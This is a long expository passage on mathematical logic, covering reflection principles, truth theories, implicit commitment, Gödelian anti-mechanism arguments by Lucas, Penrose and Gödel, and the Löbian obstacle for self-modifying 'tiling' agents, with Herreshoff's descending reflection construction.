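On the first meaning of T described above, RL(0)'s axioms hold, but T does not apply to them. If the inner T applies to nothing, then neither φ nor ¬φ is true in the inner sense, which violates the axiom for negation. So the axiom "everything RL(0) proves is true" is false on that meaning, and we had to change the meaning of T to make it correct. PA's reflection principles, by contrast, are true without any change in what PA's symbols mean. A person who accepts RL(0) because it holds on the first meaning therefore has no reason to accept RL(1).

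She does have a reason to accept local and uniform reflection for RL(0), since both hold on the first meaning. The same is true of every later theory she gets by repeating these reflection principles along genuine ordinal notations, so this progression never becomes inconsistent. Halbach is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of local or uniform reflection. For now, RL(0) is a difficulty mainly for those who think that a commitment to soundness is a commitment to global reflection with an unrestricted T.

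Forbidding T from applying to sentences that contain T does not prevent the problem, as Halbach's example with typed truth predicates shows. The theory, called IRT, has infinitely many truth predicates T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each is a compositional truth predicate for sentences whose own truth predicates all have *larger* numbers. So T₀ applies to sentences about T₁, T₁ applies to sentences about T₂, and there is no lowest level. No predicate applies to sentences containing itself, and every arithmetical sentence that IRT proves is true. But a 1989 result by Albert Visser implies that uniform reflection for IRT is inconsistent with IRT.

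IRT also shows that adding compositional truth can be much weaker than adding reflection. Removing T₀ and its axioms from IRT leaves a theory called IRT⁻. T₀ is a compositional truth predicate for the language of IRT⁻, so adding compositional truth to IRT⁻ gives IRT, which is consistent. IRT does not prove that everything IRT⁻ proves is true, because the axioms of IRT⁻ do not come from finitely many schemas. Adding that claim to IRT as an axiom produces a contradiction. Someone who reaches soundness only through compositional truth would therefore not reach this contradiction.

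IRT seems less reasonable than RL(0). Its levels are arranged like the numbers in reverse order, …, 3, 2, 1, 0, which is not a well-ordering. To explain what T₀ means, one has to explain T₁ first, and before that T₂, and so on without end. Any finite number of the predicates can have their intended meanings, which is why the theory is arithmetically sound, but they cannot all have them over the ordinary numbers. Halbach concludes that progressions must follow a well-ordering, and thinks that judging the overthinking objection requires more examples and a more precise version of the thesis. Some theories that apply T to sentences containing T avoid this problem. Zicchetti has described theories of "positive" truth in classical logic that remain consistent with global reflection.

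### Forgotten resources

Halbach ends by saying he suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion," which would explain both why the thesis is attractive and why it fails. In his account, when we accept a theory such as PA, we quickly assume that some structure satisfies it, or we also accept a theory of truth for it. We then informally prove that the theory is sound, forget what we added, and accept the reflection principle as though it came from PA alone. On this view, Feferman's work on reflective closure shows how far a particular resource can take us, rather than what was implicit in the theory from the start.

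The suspicion fits several earlier findings. CT(PA) proves the soundness of PA by an induction that PA cannot carry out, and most of its strength comes from allowing T in that induction. Isaacson's "hidden" concepts are also something a person brings to PA from outside. Brauer, who defends the thesis, makes much the same point about arguments that use a theory of truth. If someone accepts PA and such a theory, reflection is a theorem of what she explicitly accepts, and the remaining question is whether her theory of truth is justified.

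Halbach's other evidence is that we lose confidence in reflection when we lack the informal proof. People considering IRT do not feel that accepting the theory settles whether to accept global reflection for it. This is suggestive, but a defender of the thesis can reply that someone who hesitates over reflection for IRT may be hesitating over IRT itself.

Horsten offers the most direct alternative, entitlement, on which a person can come to know that a theory is consistent without having justified the claim. Halbach objects that soundness proofs are not a formality, since logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. He says that Horsten's argument would not be acceptable in a logic exam in place of a proof by induction. He also considers Horsten's thesis too bold because of PA + ¬Con(PA). This counterexample does not seem to work, because Horsten's thesis is about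 people who *know* a theory, and nobody can know PA + ¬Con(PA), whose extra axiom is false.

The exam comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because an exam tests whether a student can give a proof, while Horsten asks what a person may believe without one. His mathematician needs the concept of a theorem, but she doesn't use a truth predicate or induction on the length of proofs. So Halbach's suspicion does little to weaken Horsten's argument for Con(PA). It is a stronger objection to uniform and global reflection, for which Horsten offers no comparable argument. Progressions need uniform reflection to prove Goodstein's theorem.

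### What a soundness argument is worth

Suppose we give the soundness proof explicitly and keep track of every resource it uses. The axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so all theorems are true. Since 0=1 is not true, PA is consistent. This argument is valid, but it may be useless to someone who wonders whether PA is consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* describes how this can happen. A justification for a premise normally carries over to what follows from it. It does not if having that justification requires already having an independent justification for the conclusion. Moore's proof of a material world is a well-known candidate. He held up his hands and concluded that material things exist, but perhaps seeing a hand justifies believing that it is there only if one is already entitled to assume that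 there is a material world.

Zicchetti (2023) argues in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure* that the value of a soundness argument depends on which of two views about justification is right. On the conservative view, a person is justified in believing the axioms of PA only if she already has some justification for thinking that they are consistent, so the soundness argument cannot give her one. On the liberal view, she needs no such prior justification if she has no reason for doubt, and the argument can give her a new reason to believe Con(PA). Philosophers have disagreed for decades about the value of soundness arguments. Michael Dummett, Jean-Yves Girard and Crispin Wright thought that they have little, while Stewart Shapiro and Horsten give them some.

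In a later paper, *Soundness arguments for consistency and their epistemic value* (2024), Zicchetti argues that soundness arguments cannot justify their conclusion, and that they cannot persuade someone who is reasonably open-minded about consistency. That seems right for PA. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that PA proves 0=1 should take equally seriously the possibility that one of its axioms is false, but the argument starts by assuming that all the axioms are true.

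If Zicchetti is right, the soundness proof that Halbach asks for would not justify a belief in Con(PA), though it could still explain why PA is consistent, as Heck suggested. The conservative view also nearly reverses the thesis. On this view, a person would need confidence in the consistency of PA before she could justifiably accept PA, rather than gaining that confidence by accepting it. She would need it again at each later stage of a progression, so moving up the stages would never increase her assurance that the theory she started with is consistent.

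The circularity objection applies only to consistency. A soundness proof for PA also gives uniform reflection, and so Goodstein's theorem. Someone can be justified in believing the axioms of PA without having any opinion about Goodstein sequences, so learning from such a proof that the sequences all reach zero is not obviously circular.

### Using a theory without believing it

So far, accepting a theory has included believing it, but some people use a theory only as an instrument. William Reinhardt proposed this attitude to KF, the axioms for Kripke's truth predicate. With the usual consistency axiom, KF proves the liar sentence and also proves that the liar sentence is not true, so it is hard to believe everything KF proves. Reinhardt wanted to trust only the sentences that KF proves to be true, and to use its other theorems as tools for finding them. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit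 commitments of instrumental acceptance*, use his programme as a case study. They formulate several theories of what someone who accepts a theory instrumentally is committed to, and argue that under reasonable assumptions these commitments are non-trivial but weaker than a believer's.

A simpler case shows why the commitments should be weaker. Someone who uses the set theory ZFC only to prove Π1 sentences, such as Fermat's last theorem, relies on ZFC proving no false ones. Consistency guarantees this, so she can rely on Con(ZFC) without believing that any infinite sets exist. Similarly, someone who uses RL(ω) only for arithmetic relies on the principle that every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. This principle is correct and consistent with RL(ω), although reflection for all of RL(ω)'s sentences leads to a contradiction.

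## Whether human mathematicians resemble a progression of theories

The arguments about implicit commitment concern a person who accepts one particular theory. Turing considered more broadly how much of mathematical reasoning a progression could replace. In a section on the purpose of ordinal logics, he divided such reasoning between two faculties, which he called intuition and ingenuity.

### Intuition and ingenuity

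Turing used "intuition" to mean spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning. His example is the judgement that every positive whole number factors into primes in only one way. A mathematician can check this judgement by proving it. The proof also relies on intuition, but each of its steps is harder to doubt than the original judgement. Ingenuity is the skill of arranging propositions, figures and drawings so that the proof needs only such steps.

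A formal theory separates intuition from ingenuity more sharply. People use intuition when they accept its axioms and rules, and then need only ingenuity to choose the steps of a proof. In principle they could do without ingenuity too, because a computer can list all the theorems and a person can wait for the one she wants. Before Gödel's theorem, some logicians had hoped to replace every intuitive judgement with a finite number of rules. Turing knew this was impossible, and he asked how far one could eliminate intuition given an unlimited supply of ingenuity.

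In an ordinal logic, the only step that requires intuition is recognising that an expression names an ordinal, and the rest is calculation. Turing wanted this step to strain intuition as little as possible, but in the proofs given by his completeness theorem at ω+1, it is as hard as recognising that the Π1 sentence being proved is true. He also underestimated the step when he equated it with judging that a Π2 sentence is true. No formula of arithmetic defines Kleene's O, the set of expressions that name ordinals, so recognising its members is in general harder than judging Π2 sentences.

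Max Newman, who had introduced Turing to mathematical logic, later compared Turing's oracle for Π2 questions to a mathematician "having an idea". Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, objects that no human being could answer all these questions, and suggests that Newman's comparison better fits another oracle in the paper, which recognises names of ordinals. But that oracle is even more powerful, and it never makes a mistake, whereas Turing described intuitive judgements as "often but by no means invariably correct".

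Turing later gave mistakes a larger role. In a 1947 lecture he argued that a machine that must be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the incompleteness theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg 2020) describes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that an intelligent mind needs both discipline, which is the ability to follow rules, and initiative, which is whatever else intelligence requires. Turing wanted to find out what initiative is in people and copy it in machines. He thought that a person acquires it by absorbing other people's techniques for some twenty years before perhaps making a few discoveries of her own. Jack Copeland, whom Sieg cites, observes that the word "intuition" disappears from Turing's post-war writing on the mind, and that the idea of learning new methods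 of proof replaces it.

A simple program shows why fallibility matters here. The program accepts every Π1 sentence at first, tests the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on for counterexamples, and withdraws a sentence when it finds one. For example, it would accept Fermat's claim that 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every n, then withdraw it on reaching n = 5. Its verdict on each Π1 sentence is eventually correct, including its verdict on Con(S) for every consistent S. No consistent theory with a computable list of axioms achieves that. But the program never marks an acceptance as final. At any given time some of the sentences it accepts are false, and no general method identifies them.

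On the 1939 view, a person supplies correct judgements and a machine does everything else. On the later view, a machine can also make the judgements, provided it may revise them. Neither such a machine nor a person who learns from mistakes is simply listing the theorems of a fixed theory.

### Lucas's argument and Good's reply

The best-known argument that people can reason better than machines does not account for revision. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) concluded from Gödel's theorem that minds cannot be explained as machines. His argument has five steps.

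1. Suppose that a machine lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that a certain person can establish.
2. These sentences are the theorems of a formal theory F.
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent to the claim that F does not prove G.
4. The person can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true.
5. So she can establish a sentence that is not on the machine's list, which contradicts step 1.

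The trouble is in step 4. Gödel's argument shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. PA proves this conditional, so any F that includes PA proves it too. To go beyond F, the person has to know that F is consistent, and this can be as hard as any open problem about numbers. For example, if F is PA with Fermat's last theorem as an extra axiom, then F is consistent exactly if the theorem is true, so nobody could see that G was true for this F before Wiles's proof.

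Feferman quotes Lucas's reply at length in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*. F is supposed to represent the person's own mind, and Lucas thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency. He argued that we must assume we are consistent if we are to think at all, and that we can resolve to withdraw one side of any contradiction we find. But this resolution only has a point if contradictions might arise, so it does not amount to knowing that they won't.

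Even a person certain of her own consistency would need further information to complete step 4. She trusts her reasoning under the description "what I can establish", while Con(F) is about the output of a certain program. Trust does not automatically carry over from one description to another, as the theory PA*, whose definition conceals Fermat's last theorem, showed, so she would also have to know that the program lists what she can establish.

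Lucas later argued that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency when proposing it as a model of a mind. Feferman answers that the mechanist can decline to do so. Gödel and Kreisel had both allowed that we might one day have empirical evidence, for instance from brain research, that a particular machine accounts for all our mathematical reasoning. Such evidence might give us a reason to believe G, but not a mathematical proof of it, so it would not take us beyond F. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed that, in a natural formal theory of knowledge, one can consistently suppose that a person knows she is some machine, as long as she does not know which.

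The statistician I. J. Good raised a different objection in *Human and Machine Logic* (Good 2003, first published in 1967). He grants that a person can add the Gödel sentence G of any given theory F, but replies that a machine can too, because constructing G from F is mechanical. A second computer that did this "could put the human operator out of job". One can even program the original computer to add the Gödel sentences of F, of the enlarged theory, and so on, and to print the theorems of all the resulting theories. This program corresponds to stage ω, and its own Gödel sentence leads to stage ω+1.

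At each further stage, the competing mind and machine need a way to represent a larger ordinal by whole numbers. Good therefore argued that anyone who believes minds surpass machines has to argue from transfinite counting, not from Gödel's theorem. He believed that a well-written program could count as far as any person. To make a case, his opponents would have to describe how to improve on a program, and someone could then program that improvement.

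Lucas (2003), in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, concedes that this contest of superiority would end in a draw, since the person can beat any given machine and the mechanist can always build another. But he had proposed a matching game, in which the mechanist has to specify one machine that equals a certain person, and the person then refutes that particular claim. A second machine that would have passed the test doesn't help the mechanist, because it was not the one specified. Turing had similarly written in 1950 that a person's victory over one machine would not be a victory over all machines at once.

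This is a fair answer to Good, but in the matching game the person must still carry out step 4 for the machine the mechanist has specified.

Moving the contest to the ordinals does not remove this difficulty. No computable rule generates all the notations in O and nothing else, but this alone does not favour the person. Suppose the machine iterates reflection along every notation on some computable list. If all of them are genuine, Turing's method of laying orderings end to end gives a longer one, and a computer can apply it as easily as a person. But no computer can always recognise that a list contains only genuine notations when it does. A person would have to do this to win, and Lucas gives no reason to think that people always can. Asked about a critic of his argument, he told the website Simply Charly that "a mind is not confined to algorithmic procedures", which is the conclusion he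 set out to prove. Good has not proved his side either, since he offers no program that recognises every notation that people can recognise.

### Penrose on recognising soundness

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to explain how people could carry out step 4. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he argued that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, which is a more cautious conclusion than Lucas's. According to Feferman's reconstruction in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, we know that a theory is sound because we understand what it is about, and so see that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Having accepted the theory on these grounds, we must also accept its Gödel sentence, which the theory does not prove. If this is right, human understanding provides what a progression needs at each successor step.

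Feferman lists several technical errors in Penrose's book. For instance, Penrose claims that a consistent theory always remains consistent when its consistency statement is added, but PA + ¬Con(PA) is a counterexample. Feferman does not think the errors alone undermine the argument, but he raises two other objections to it.

We can know that a theory's Gödel sentence is true without understanding the theory's intended meaning. We only need to know that the theory is consistent, and proof theorists can often establish this by reducing the theory to another that we have better reasons to trust. They have done this for several theories that appear to be about arbitrary sets of numbers.

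The other objection is that set theory may not have the definite meaning that Penrose relies on. Gödel is the most famous defender of the view that sets exist independently of us. But in a 1933 lecture he conceded that the axioms of set theory, if we read them as meaningful statements, presuppose a form of Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind".

Even if we accept Penrose's cautious conclusion, mathematicians could be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know is sound. Penrose points out that mathematicians correct their errors, and infers that an idealised mathematician would be consistent. Feferman asks whether even such a mathematician could be mathematically certain of this. The program that withdraws refuted Π1 sentences also corrects every error eventually, but it always has more to correct.

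Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers the second argument in Penrose's book much more interesting than the first. It is meant to show that a mathematician cannot even consistently believe that a particular theory F captures her reasoning. Suppose she believes this. She also believes that whatever she can establish is true. Let F′ be F together with the hypothesis "F captures my reasoning". From these beliefs she concludes that F′ proves only truths, and hence that F′ is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But she has derived this sentence from the hypothesis by her own reasoning, so F′ should prove it, which is impossible if F′ is consistent.

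In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro replies that Penrose's argument seems to apply the notions of truth and knowability without restriction. If so, its premises are inconsistent, as with the liar sentence. The usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist need not share.

Löb's theorem leads to a similar diagnosis. If □φ means "I can establish φ" and this notion satisfies the three derivability conditions, then by Löb's argument a mathematician who can establish □φ → φ for every sentence φ can establish every sentence, including 0=1. This follows whether or not she is a machine, so the contradiction is no evidence against mechanism. It comes from her unlimited confidence in her own reasoning. In a progression, no stage includes such confidence in itself, because each contains reflection axioms only for earlier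 stages. If people resemble a progression, they lack the self-knowledge that Penrose's second argument requires.

### The developing mind

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. In his 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. This is because if some consistent theory F captures everything people can prove, then Con(F) is true but people can't prove it. Feferman reports that Gödel was convinced of the first alternative but knew he had no unassailable proof of it.

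Gödel looked for one in the way mathematical understanding grows. In a 1972 note, which Sieg discusses, he wrote that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developding". As we use abstract terms, we understand them more precisely and come to understand more of them. At each stage we have only finitely many such terms, but their number might grow without limit. Gödel's main example was forming stronger and stronger axioms of infinity, which assert that larger and larger sets exist. An earlier version of the note also mentioned defining well-orderings for larger and larger ordinals, which a progression depends on being able to do. He admitted that neither process was yet a well-defined procedure.

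Gödel presented the note as a correction of Turing, whom he took to have argued in 1936 that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Sieg thinks this misreads Turing, whose 1936 paper analysed a person calculating by fixed rules, which is not supposed to change anyone's understanding. On Sieg's reading, the two men later pursued parallel questions. For both, the step from one formal theory to a stronger one is not mechanical. Gödel hoped for a uniform method that would draw every new axiom from the concept of set, whereas Turing expected new steps to come from learning and experiment, and so to depend on the particular situation.

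Like Gödel's method, a progression uses the same principle at each step. But a new axiom of infinity is supposed to result from a better understanding of sets, whereas adding Con(S) does not require a better understanding of any abstract term.

The mind develops, but this does not show that it surpasses machines. A program that rewrites itself by a fixed rule is still a single program, and a computer can list everything that program will produce. Teachers, experience or chance may change how a mind develops in ways that nobody could calculate in advance, but machines can learn from these too. Gödel needed the mind to develop systematically but beyond any computable rule, and he offered no evidence that human mathematics develops this way.

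In his 1951 lecture, Gödel called mathematics inexhaustible. Franzén, who used the word as the title of a 2004 book, drew the more modest lesson that no theory whose axioms we recognise as true contains all the arithmetic we can know, but that we cannot conclude from this that we can prove more than any given consistent theory. For many theories we have no idea whether they are consistent, and one of them might contain everything that people will ever prove.

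Inexhaustibility also does not imply that we can keep adding reflection principles through all the ordinals that have notations. To accept a notation beyond the autonomous ones, a person needs a reason that the reflection principles do not provide.

### Open-ended principles

Feferman came to think that both sides had misdescribed the mechanist's position by equating it with the thesis that the theorems people can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal theory. He compares this with the study of language, where linguists want to explain how speakers produce correct sentences, not merely list them. A mechanist should similarly want to explain how people arrive at proofs. People seem to do this through heuristic reasoning and insight, rather than by listing theorems until the right one appears, and they can check a proof mechanically only once they have it.

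Feferman also objects that a formal theory has a fixed language, which mathematical practice does not. He therefore proposed that mathematical thought is "completely constrained by some open-ended schematic formal system". Such a system has finitely many principles with placeholders, like the P in his schematic version of PA. Anyone who accepts one of these principles also accepts it for any meaningful vocabulary she later acquires.

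On this account, someone who accepts PA can come to accept its soundness without adding a reflection principle. If she acquires the concept of truth and accepts its compositional axioms, the open-ended induction schema she already accepts extends to formulas containing the truth predicate. The resulting theory, CT(PA), proves that PA is sound.

Feferman gives several reasons to think that no fixed language contains every mathematical concept. Most current concepts are definable in set theory, but a category, roughly a collection of objects with maps between them, can be too large to be a set. Intuitionists and other constructive mathematicians use concepts that set theory, with its classical logic, does not directly capture. Mathematicians have also been adding concepts since ancient Greece. Even if the language of set theory could express every concept so far, Tarski's theorem implies that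 it could not express its own notion of truth.

The proposal fits mathematical practice better than a fixed theory does, but it makes fewer predictions. Feferman allows new concepts to come with specific principles, like the compositional axioms for truth. An open-ended system does not limit these principles, so it does not determine what people will eventually prove. Feferman calls the idea rather speculative and points out that Gödel's theorem could no more disprove it than it could the original thesis. The proposal is a more plausible form of mechanism, but we have no direct evidence that finitely many schemas constrain all mathematical thought.

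### What mathematicians add in practice

Most mathematicians never need to move to a stronger theory. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, observes that the incompleteness theorem has had profound effects on the foundations of mathematics but very little effect on mathematical practice. One reason is that mathematicians rarely need anything close to the full strength of the accepted axioms. Feferman cites results showing that relatively weak theories can formalise most everyday mathematics, and that a theory reducible to PA appears to be enough for all the mathematics that scientists apply.

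The well-known cases where mathematicians go beyond a standard theory don't look like steps in a progression. Adding one round of uniform reflection to PA is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, but Goodstein proved it using infinite ordinals, decades before anyone showed that PA can't prove it.

Set theory provides a more striking case. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues wanted to work freely with large categories, so they assumed that every set belongs to a "universe", a set large enough to contain the results of all the usual constructions. The set theory ZFC does not prove that uncountable universes exist. If U is an uncountable universe, all the axioms of ZFC hold when we take "set" to mean "member of U". Since U contains the ordinary natural numbers, every arithmetical sentence that ZFC proves is true.

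The assumption therefore implies the consistency of ZFC and of every theory obtained by iterating local or uniform reflection over ZFC along a notation in O. The axioms of ZFC hold in U, and each reflection axiom holds there if the preceding theory does, so by induction along the notation every theory in the progression holds in U. A single new axiom thus achieves more than a long series of reflection steps, and Grothendieck adopted it because it was useful in geometry.

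Some of set theorists' reasons for new axioms are closer to reflection. Their own "reflection principle" is that any statement true of the universe of all sets is already true within some set. But this is a claim about how large the universe is, not about what a theory proves. Gödel also suggested that an axiom could earn acceptance through its consequences, for instance by giving much simpler proofs of results that people can already prove without it. A progression has no counterpart to this, since it adds an axiom only because of trust in earlier ones.

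Proof theorists add reflection principles explicitly, usually to compare the strength of theories and seldom to settle a question from another part of mathematics. Set theorists use consistency statements in much the same way.

These are individual cases, and logicians discuss them because they are unusual. Nobody seems to have collected systematic evidence, such as a survey or a study of published proofs, on how often mathematicians extend their assumptions because they trust the old ones and how often because they have a new concept. We also don't know how many would accept Con(ZFC) if asked, or what reason they would give. Some of Horsten's acquaintances became more cautious about ZFC once they thought about its consistency, which is slight evidence that reflecting on a theory can lower a person's trust in it.

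### Likenesses and differences

The similarity is closest for a logician who accepts PA, considers it as a whole and concludes that it is consistent. She can repeat this step, and if she insists on a proof before using each new ordinal, an autonomous progression describes quite well what she may do next. But most mathematicians have no explicit starting theory. They learned arithmetic from examples and met axioms later, if at all. Several theories fit what they accept equally well, and reflecting on one may give different results from reflecting on another.

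People also make mistakes, which sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. A progression only adds axioms, so if its starting theory is inconsistent, every later stage is too. Mathematicians can instead abandon axioms that lead to a contradiction. When Russell found one in Frege's system, they looked for weaker axioms that would still support the mathematics they wanted.

A progression has infinitely many theorems, but each person proves only finitely many in a lifetime. In a 1998 paper that Feferman summarises, Shapiro asked what "everything the mind can prove" then means. It could mean everything one person could prove in principle, or everything all mathematicians could prove together. Even the whole community will probably die out, so both readings require us to ignore some actual human limits. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) explicitly defines the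 question in terms of an idealised mind rather than actual minds. Feferman adds that the idealised mind must also understand sentences of any length. Anyone who ignores these limits must also decide whether to assume that the mind makes no errors, and the answer to the question depends partly on that decision.

We also don't know whether an idealised person could recognise more good notations (members of O) than any single computable rule generates. What actual people do cannot settle this, because they will only ever recognise finitely many notations, and for any finite collection there is a program that lists exactly its members.

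## Tiling agents and trust in successors

In a progression, the stronger theories contain reflection axioms for the weaker ones. An artificial agent that designs its own successor needs trust to run in the opposite direction, because it has to establish that the successor will reason reliably before building it. By Löb's theorem, it can't do this for a successor that uses its own theory or a stronger one. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled this situation and looked for ways around the obstacle. They developed the work partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of successors of essentially its own design, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

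### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in this model has a goal and a theory T, which contains PA. (In this section T is a theory, not a truth predicate.) An action b is safe, written Safe(b), if carrying it out either achieves the goal or changes nothing relevant. The agent carries out b only after it finds a proof of Safe(b) in T. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing.

Building another agent is also an action, so the same rule applies. The parent has to prove that building the child is safe, which requires proving that whatever the child does is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require the parent to reason about all the child's possible actions in general, rather than predict them one by one. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A parent that could predict each action would gain little from having a child, just as someone who could predict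 a chess program's every move could play as well without it. To reason in general, the parent might, for example, examine the child's design and verify that its motors start only after a proof checker has accepted a proof.

The model is an idealisation, because real agents act on evidence and probabilities, but using proofs makes the question precise. If the parent can check the child's entire design, and the child acts only on proofs, it seems the parent should be able to trust the child completely.

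### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that the child has the same goal as the parent and also uses T, and let □ mean provability in T.

1. From the child's design, the parent proves that for every action b, if the child does b, then □Safe(b).
2. To approve the child, the parent has to prove that for every action b, if the child does b, then Safe(b).
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs "for every b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)".

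Line 3 is an axiom of uniform reflection for T, and the parent would have to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for a particular b only if it already proves Safe(b). The Löbian obstacle is that T could therefore prove line 3 only if it proved that every action is safe, including dangerous ones.

The parent could avoid the difficulty by checking each of the child's proofs before the child acts, but the parent would then be making every decision itself. The same difficulty arises for a single agent that is about to rewrite its own program. It also arises for an agent that leaves its program alone and plans to do tomorrow whatever it has proved safe by then, since it needs line 3 for tomorrow's proofs.

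There may be nothing wrong with either agent. If T is sound, line 3 is true, and an engineer who believes T is sound can approve the child immediately. The parent can't, because it can reason only with T.

### Agents indexed by ordinals

One remedy is to give the parent a stronger theory than the child. Let T(α) be T with α rounds of uniform reflection, using a natural notation for the ordinals. Agent α reasons in T(α). If β is below α, T(α) contains uniform reflection for T(β). This supplies line 3 for a child that reasons in T(β), so agent α may build agent β.

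An agent that reasons in T(α) cannot build an agent at its own level or above. If β is at least α, then T(β) proves everything T(α) proves. So if T(α) proved that T(β) is reliable about safety, it would also prove its own reliability about safety, and Löb's theorem applies again.

Each generation thus has a lower ordinal than the one before. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so every chain of successors is finite. For example, agent 3 can build agent 2, which can build agent 1, which can build agent 0. Agent 0 can still act, but it can't approve any successor that reasons in T.

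Starting at ω removes any fixed limit on the number of generations. T(ω) contains reflection for every T(n), so agent ω can build agent 5 or agent 1,000,000. But it must choose one, and if it builds agent 1,000,000, at most a million generations can follow. It can't avoid the choice by proving the single statement that T(n) is reliable for every n. Every proof in T(ω) is a proof in some T(n), so that statement would amount to reflection for T(ω) itself.

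Larger ordinals allow more choices of this kind. Agent ω·2 can build agent ω+n for any finite n. After n more generations the chain reaches ω, and that agent chooses another finite number. Agent ω² first chooses how many times its descendants can make such a choice. Chains starting from ε₀ can be as long as Goodstein sequences, but like those sequences, they are always finite.

Each generation also has a weaker theory. If T is PA, agent 1 can prove Goodstein's theorem and agent 0 can't. A parent can reduce this loss by passing on results it has already proved. Suppose agent 1 has proved φ and builds a child that reasons in PA + φ. If PA + φ proves Safe(b), then PA proves φ → Safe(b). By uniform reflection for PA, this conditional is true, and since φ is true, so is Safe(b). So agent 1 can give its child Goodstein's theorem as an axiom, but it can't pass on its own ability to approve successors,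 which a long chain requires.

### A descending sequence that fails

The chains end because the theories T(α) are built up from a lowest one. Perhaps we could do without one. Let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on be theories such that each Uₙ consists of PA and uniform reflection for Uₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in U₀ could then build one that reasons in U₁, and so on forever. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this type, even though the definition looks circular because each theory depends on the next.

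Unfortunately, all the theories in the sequence are inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves X. Every Uₙ contains PA, so every Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. By its reflection axioms, Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Uₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so X is true.
3. PA can carry out lines 1 and 2, so PA proves that if PA proves X, then X.
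4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Since PA is sound, X is true.

The argument uses the reflection axioms only to show that each theory proves the consistency of the next, so weakening them to Con(Uₙ₊₁) would not help. It applies to any sequence for which PA can prove, in a single statement, that every theory contains PA and proves the consistency of the next.

In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) wrote that an ascending hierarchy can be seen as the result of continued reflection on what one already accepts, whereas descending hierarchies "rest on presumption". Someone who accepts U₀ claims to know that U₁ is reliable, but the support for U₁ includes the claim that U₂ is reliable, and so on, without ever reaching a theory that has independent support. The truth predicates of IRT were ungrounded in the same way because they had no lowest level.

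### Herreshoff's construction

Herreshoff's repair makes each theory's trust in the next conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let Hₙ be PA together with the axioms

ψ(n) → ∀x (Hₙ₊₁ proves φ(x) → φ(x))

for every formula φ. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, ψ(n) is true for every n. For each particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by examining the number n. So H₀ proves uniform reflection for H₁, H₁ proves it for H₂, and so on without end.

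The argument against the Uₙ no longer works, because PA can't prove the single statement that every theory in the sequence does this. It would have to prove ∀n ψ(n), which is Con(ZFC).

Visser had already found a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves uniform reflection for the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives a version of Visser's proof that also shows the Hₙ are consistent if ZFC is. This proof starts by assuming, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent.

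1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the special axioms of Hₙ add nothing, and Hₙ has the same theorems as PA.
2. Then Hₙ₋₁ amounts to PA with one round of uniform reflection, Hₙ₋₂ to PA with two rounds, and H₀ to PA with n rounds. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, H₀ is consistent. Equivalently, ZFC proves that if H₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
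4. Now suppose that H₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by checking the proof, and by line 3 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, H₀ is too. H₀ proves Con(H₁), and a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentence, so H₁ is also consistent. The same step applies to all the later theories.

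Agents that use these theories don't run out of successors. Every Hₙ contains PA with any finite number of rounds of uniform reflection, so every agent in this chain is at least as strong as agent ω, and none has to choose a finite level.

If the axiom "ψ(n) holds for every n" is added to each Hₙ, the resulting theories always meet the condition on trust, so the argument that refuted the Uₙ can be adapted to show that they are all inconsistent. Each Hₙ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n. This means that every agent in the chain falsely believes that ZFC is inconsistent, although it can prove ψ(n) for each particular n. Like PA + ¬Con(PA), the Hₙ are consistent but ω-inconsistent. They can be true only in structures that contain "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on.

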